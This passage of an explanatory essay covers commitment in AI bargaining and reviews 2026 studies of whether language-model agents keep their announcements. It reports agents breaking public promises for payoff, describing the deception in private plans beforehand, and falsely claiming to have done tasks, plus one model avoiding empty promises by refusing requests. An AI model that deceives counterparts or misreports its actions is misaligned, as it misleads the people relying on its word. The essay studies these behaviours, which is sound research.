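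This may not be enough reassurance. Suppose the AI that demands 80 percent does so only because it expects renegotiation to make any conflict less harmful, and would otherwise have asked for 50. The other AI asks for 50 percent in either case, so they would have reached a deal if renegotiation had been impossible. Their programs satisfy participation independence, and renegotiation improves on the outcome of their incompatible demands. But the AI that asked for 50 percent is worse off than it would have been without renegotiation. DiGiovanni's stricter standard, *foreknowledge independence*, would rule out the 80 percent demand, because the AI would not have made it if it had known that its opponent wouldn't renegotiate.

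### Better than the default, but is it the best choice?

Oesterheld has pointed out what he calls a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements, which exists even if nobody raises their demands. The theory compares an improvement with one default, such as telling a delegate to play the original game as well as it can, but a player usually has other options. In Chicken with the option to Concede, player 1 could submit a program that always Dares. If player 1 expects player 2 to give way to this program, it expects to get 5, whereas it might get only 3 in the token game. Player 1 knows that the token game is at least as good as the original game, but not whether the token game is better than always Daring.

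The proof that a safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium shows only that player 1 should join if player 2 has already submitted the matching program. There is also an equilibrium in which player 1's program always Dares and player 2's Swerves, and player 1 may hope for that one instead.

One possible answer is for the player to decide in stages, adopting the improvement first and only then considering other commitments. It still needs a reason to decide in that order, since it could commit to Dare first.

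DiGiovanni and colleagues take a different approach, in which a player can add renegotiation to whatever program it prefers, and no program is treated as the default. If player 1 wants to always Dare, it can submit a program that Dares but will renegotiate if player 2 does the same. Player 1 still gets 5 if player 2 gives way, and it avoids a collision if player 2 has submitted a similar program.

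This depends on player 2 being as ready to Swerve against the new program as against one that would never renegotiate. If player 2 can renegotiate too, the fallback may give it 1 even if it refuses to Swerve, which is the same as it would get by Swerving. Player 1 then has to trust player 2 to Swerve when player 2 has no reason to prefer it.

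## Do today's AI agents keep the commitments they make?

A language model, like a person, can say "I will Swerve" and then not do it. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it or by breaking it. People often keep their word anyway, out of habit or conscience, which raises the question of whether language models do too.

An agent's commitment can fail because the agent prefers to do something else when the time comes, because it can't do what it promised, or because the other side doesn't believe the promise. A penalty might make a reluctant agent follow through, but it won't help if the agent is unable to. Studies published in 2026 tested these failures separately.

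### Promises that someone else wrote

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, play six games with three to five players each. Each prompt explained the rules, told the model to maximise its payout, and listed what it and the other players had publicly announced. The model then chose its real action in private. The researchers assigned all the announcements so that every model faced the same situations.

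In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive meal gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, and a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. If one of five diners switches from cheap to expensive, that diner gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, because the others cover the rest. But if everyone orders the expensive meal, each diner's enjoyment exceeds their payment by $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

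The models broke their announcements in 56.6 percent of situations on average, from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A player that ignored its own announcement and chose the action with the highest payoff if the others kept theirs would break its announcement 66.7 percent of the time on average. It would do so half the time in the three games with two actions, because half the assigned announcements name the other action, and five times in six in the three games with six actions. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7 percent, and those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were close, so these three models' announcements seem to have made almost no difference to what they did.

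The researchers also worked out who would gain from each broken announcement if everyone else kept theirs. Models took 72.9 percent of their chances to gain without hurting the group and 38.4 percent of their chances to gain at the group's expense. Some of this difference comes from the games rather than from restraint. In the Weakest Link game, players choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns $3 times the lowest effort in the group minus $2 times their own. Suppose a player has announced 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2. Keeping its word would lose the player $4. Dropping to 0 would avoid the loss but hurt the group, while dropping to 2 would earn $2 and hurt nobody, so even a selfish player would choose 2. In the Diner's Dilemma, where the only profitable way to break an announcement is at the others' expense, five of the nine models took every such opportunity.

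Agents sometimes broke their announcements without helping anyone. In the El Farol Bar game, going to a bar pays $10 if fewer than half the players go and costs $5 otherwise, while staying home pays nothing. With three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did the opposite of what it had announced, which made it worse off as often as better off.

Shi and colleagues then used GPT-5.1 to review the models' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. About half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, with the share ranging from 19 percent for Qwen3-235B to 83 percent for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the broken announcements came from unreflective payoff-seeking rather than deliberate deception. That fits the comparison above, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model might have noticed that it was breaking its announcement without mentioning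 it. The models also had little reason to treat the announcements as binding, because they hadn't chosen to make them.

### Planning to break a promise

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much the same team, let the agents write their own announcements. Five copies of one model played each of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and say. The agents made public announcements in turn, then chose their actions. Afterwards, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

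The table shows how often the agents broke their announcements. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that the agents had already described in their private plans.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| **El Farol Bar** | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
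| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| **Public Goods** | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| **Weakest Link** | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Overall, in about four in five cases where an agent broke its announcement, its plan had already described doing so. But the prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. A written plan also may not reflect the process that produces the choice.

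No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it announced in the Weakest Link game, but this doesn't show that its announcements constrained its choices. When everyone else makes the maximum effort, a player who makes less lowers its own payoff.

Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents all announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. In the second round they broke only 6 percent of their announcements, because they had mostly stopped promising to order the cheap meal. They still ordered the expensive one and earned about $2 each. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in the Public Goods game, where players can pay into a shared fund that benefits everyone. By the last round its agents broke only 5 percent of their announcements, but they were contributing almost nothing.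 Claude's agents also became more honest in that game, but their average payoff rose from $5.00 to $6.07, out of the $7.50 possible if everyone contributed fully.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses $5 unless at least one player volunteers. If anyone does, volunteers get nothing and the others get $1 each. In the first round, 98 of the 100 Llama agents across the 20 runs said they would volunteer, and none of them did. Each may have been counting on the others to volunteer as promised.

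### When different models meet

In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent announcing first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82 per round, while they earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. When the Llama agent announced last, after seeing the other announcements, it did even worse.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as nonbinding. If the other models announce that they will order the cheap meal, Llama orders it, but the others then order the expensive one.

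The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In all-Llama groups, the agents nearly always announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. Llama may therefore just tend to order the cheap meal, which alone would let the others take advantage of it. The lone Llama agent also broke about half of its own announcements. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reversed and the Llama agents earned $2.85 more than the others, but with three Claude agents they still earned $2.70 less. The results show that an agent's payoff can depend heavily on which models it plays with, but they don't show that a different reading of announcements is the cause. A clearer test would have Llama play without seeing any announcements.

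### Promises an agent cannot keep

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title term for promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it can't keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. Anyone who knows the agent's tools can recognize such a promise as soon as the agent makes it.

Four small models with publicly available weights received 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. When the models had no tools and the prompt didn't describe their limits, 45.9 percent of the replies failed. The model promised something it couldn't do in 37.2 percent of replies and claimed to have done something it hadn't in 8.7 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in only 4.4 percent of its replies. Its rate was low mostly because it said that it couldn't help or told users how to do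 the task themselves.

GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. Compared with human judges, it labelled too many replies as failures. Even if every such disagreement were counted in the small models' favour, their failure rate would still be at least 31.5 percent.

Adding a few sentences about what the model could and couldn't do cut the small models' failure rate to 25 percent. When the models had a scheduling tool, the rate was 14.8 percent without the extra sentences, and adding them made no difference. Stricter instructions helped more, but made the models refuse some requests they could have fulfilled. The most effective fix was a program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite it if it contained an empty promise. This made the reply more honest, but didn't set the reminder the model had promised.

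These were ordinary user requests, so the models had no opponent to mislead. But a negotiating agent could make the same mistake. If it offers to hold a price until Friday, it needs a lasting record of the offer and the authority to honour it. A rival that knows the agent will remember nothing next week can ignore its threat to retaliate then.

### Does a model believe a contract?

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when the other side has made a commitment. The researchers wrote 1,535 short scenarios about high-stakes decisions, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, two rival defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The same model answers for each side separately, and the researchers combine the answers.

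Six models were told that the other party had signed a binding contract to take the cooperative action, with independent monitoring and heavy penalties. This raised the share of answers that gave the best total outcome only from 62 to 65 percent. In the scenarios based on Chicken, it raised the share of cases in which both sides went straight and crashed from 6 to 38 percent. A non-binding message from the other party raised the crash rate to 26 percent.

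The crashes suggest that the models believed the contract, since the best response to Swerve is Dare. Each side read that the other had promised to Swerve, but nothing actually bound either of them. A real contract binding one driver would have made that driver Swerve and prevented the crash. The small overall improvement isn't evidence that the models doubted the contract. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract that binds only the other side gives a player no reason to cooperate.

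The best results came from telling the models that a respected mediator had recommended the cooperative action. This raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points even though the recommendation was not binding, so the models may have been responding to advice as well as incentives.

The experiment didn't include the commitment Schelling had in mind, in which the other driver has bound itself to go straight. It also stated the contract as a fact, so it doesn't show whether a model would check an opponent's claim to have signed one. A model that accepted such claims without proof would be easy to bluff.

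### What could bind an agent?

An owner can place a language model inside an ordinary program that limits what the model can do. If the house buyer's agent can make payments only through a program that blocks anything above $16,000, it can't make a larger payment, no matter what the model attempts or tells the seller. This removes an option, much like locking the steering wheel. It works for limits that a program can check, but not for a promise to bargain in good faith.

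Keeping the model and its instructions fixed is less reliable, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. In the one-shot games, Shi and colleagues asked each question five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93 percent of situations, while Qwen3-30B did so in only 22 percent. An owner who rents a model from another company may also be unable to keep it unchanged. Cobben and colleagues could not repeat their tests on two of their 15 models because the providers had withdrawn those models.

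The other side might want to inspect the agent's instructions and confirm that the agent is using them. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes hardware that can help, called a *trusted execution environment*. This is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. It can produce cryptographic proof of which program is running there. Several chipmakers sell such hardware, and on one type of Nvidia chip it slows language models by less than 7 percent. However, researchers have extracted secrets from some of these environments by studying timing or patterns of memory use.

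Even a perfect seal would prove only which model and instructions were running. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62 percent in another, so an opponent can't predict what a model will do just by knowing which model it is. The opponent may also need to inspect the surrounding program, as with the three-step surrogate-goal system.

In escrow, each side deposits money with a third party and loses the deposit if it breaks its promise. No one has to predict what the model will do. In the Diner's Dilemma with five diners, a diner gains $3.80 by switching from the cheap meal to the expensive one, so a $4 deposit would make it worthwhile to keep a promise to order the cheap one. A model that follows payoffs as closely as GPT-5-mini did should then keep its promise, provided its instructions count the deposit as part of its payout. If the model ignores the deposit and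 breaks its promise, its owner loses the money, so escrow gives the owner a reason to choose a model that keeps promises. Escrow can't help an agent do something it lacks the tools to do, and the third party has to be able to see what the agent did.

In a related test from the *GT-HARMBENCH* experiment, the scenario included a penalty that the model's own side would pay for not cooperating. This penalty improved outcomes more than a contract that bound only the other party did. But it existed only as a sentence in the prompt, with no money at stake.

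Schlegel and Sun propose using sealed hardware to let an agent commit to forgetting. Suppose a company wants to buy a secret formula. It won't pay without seeing the formula, and the seller won't show it for free, because the company could then use it without paying. The company could send an AI agent to inspect the formula inside a sealed environment that deletes everything if the agent decides not to buy. The company then can't use the formula without paying, so the seller can safely show it to the agent.

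Forgetting might also help in ordinary bargaining, because an agent known to forget earlier offers can't build a reputation for stubbornness by rejecting them. This might shorten standoffs like those Abreu and Gul studied, but an agent that forgets too much may also forget its own promises. Schlegel and Sun's argument is theoretical and doesn't test whether a real agent could forget this way. Deleting the information inside the sealed environment doesn't prove that no copy exists elsewhere, and the company learns something about the formula even from a decision not to buy.

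### From simple games to real negotiations

These studies are a reason not to rely on a promise alone from an agent instructed to maximise its payout. They don't show how often agents in real negotiations break promises, and Shi and colleagues warn against using their figures that way. The games had no lawsuits and no customers who might leave after a broken promise. Many of the models tested are also no longer among the best available.

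The wording of a game can greatly change how models behave. When Cobben and colleagues presented prisoner's dilemmas as realistic stories, both copies of Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time. When given bare tables of payoffs instead, the copies never cooperated. The announcement games are closer to the bare tables, so models might keep their word more often in a realistic negotiation. But an agent whose company tells it to get the best possible price may behave as models did in the announcement games.

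Real negotiations also involve many partial deals. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, drew on interviews with humanitarian negotiators and documents from a climate negotiation exercise. In their games, pairs of players take turns agreeing to specific actions, and each agreement affects what others will accept later. They compared several algorithms for choosing deals, and none was best in every kind of game. An algorithm that chooses deals only for their immediate gains can miss one that brings a loss now but makes a better deal possible later. Because the rules make every commitment permanent, the benchmark tests how well an agent chooses its commitments but can't show whether it would keep them if it could back out.
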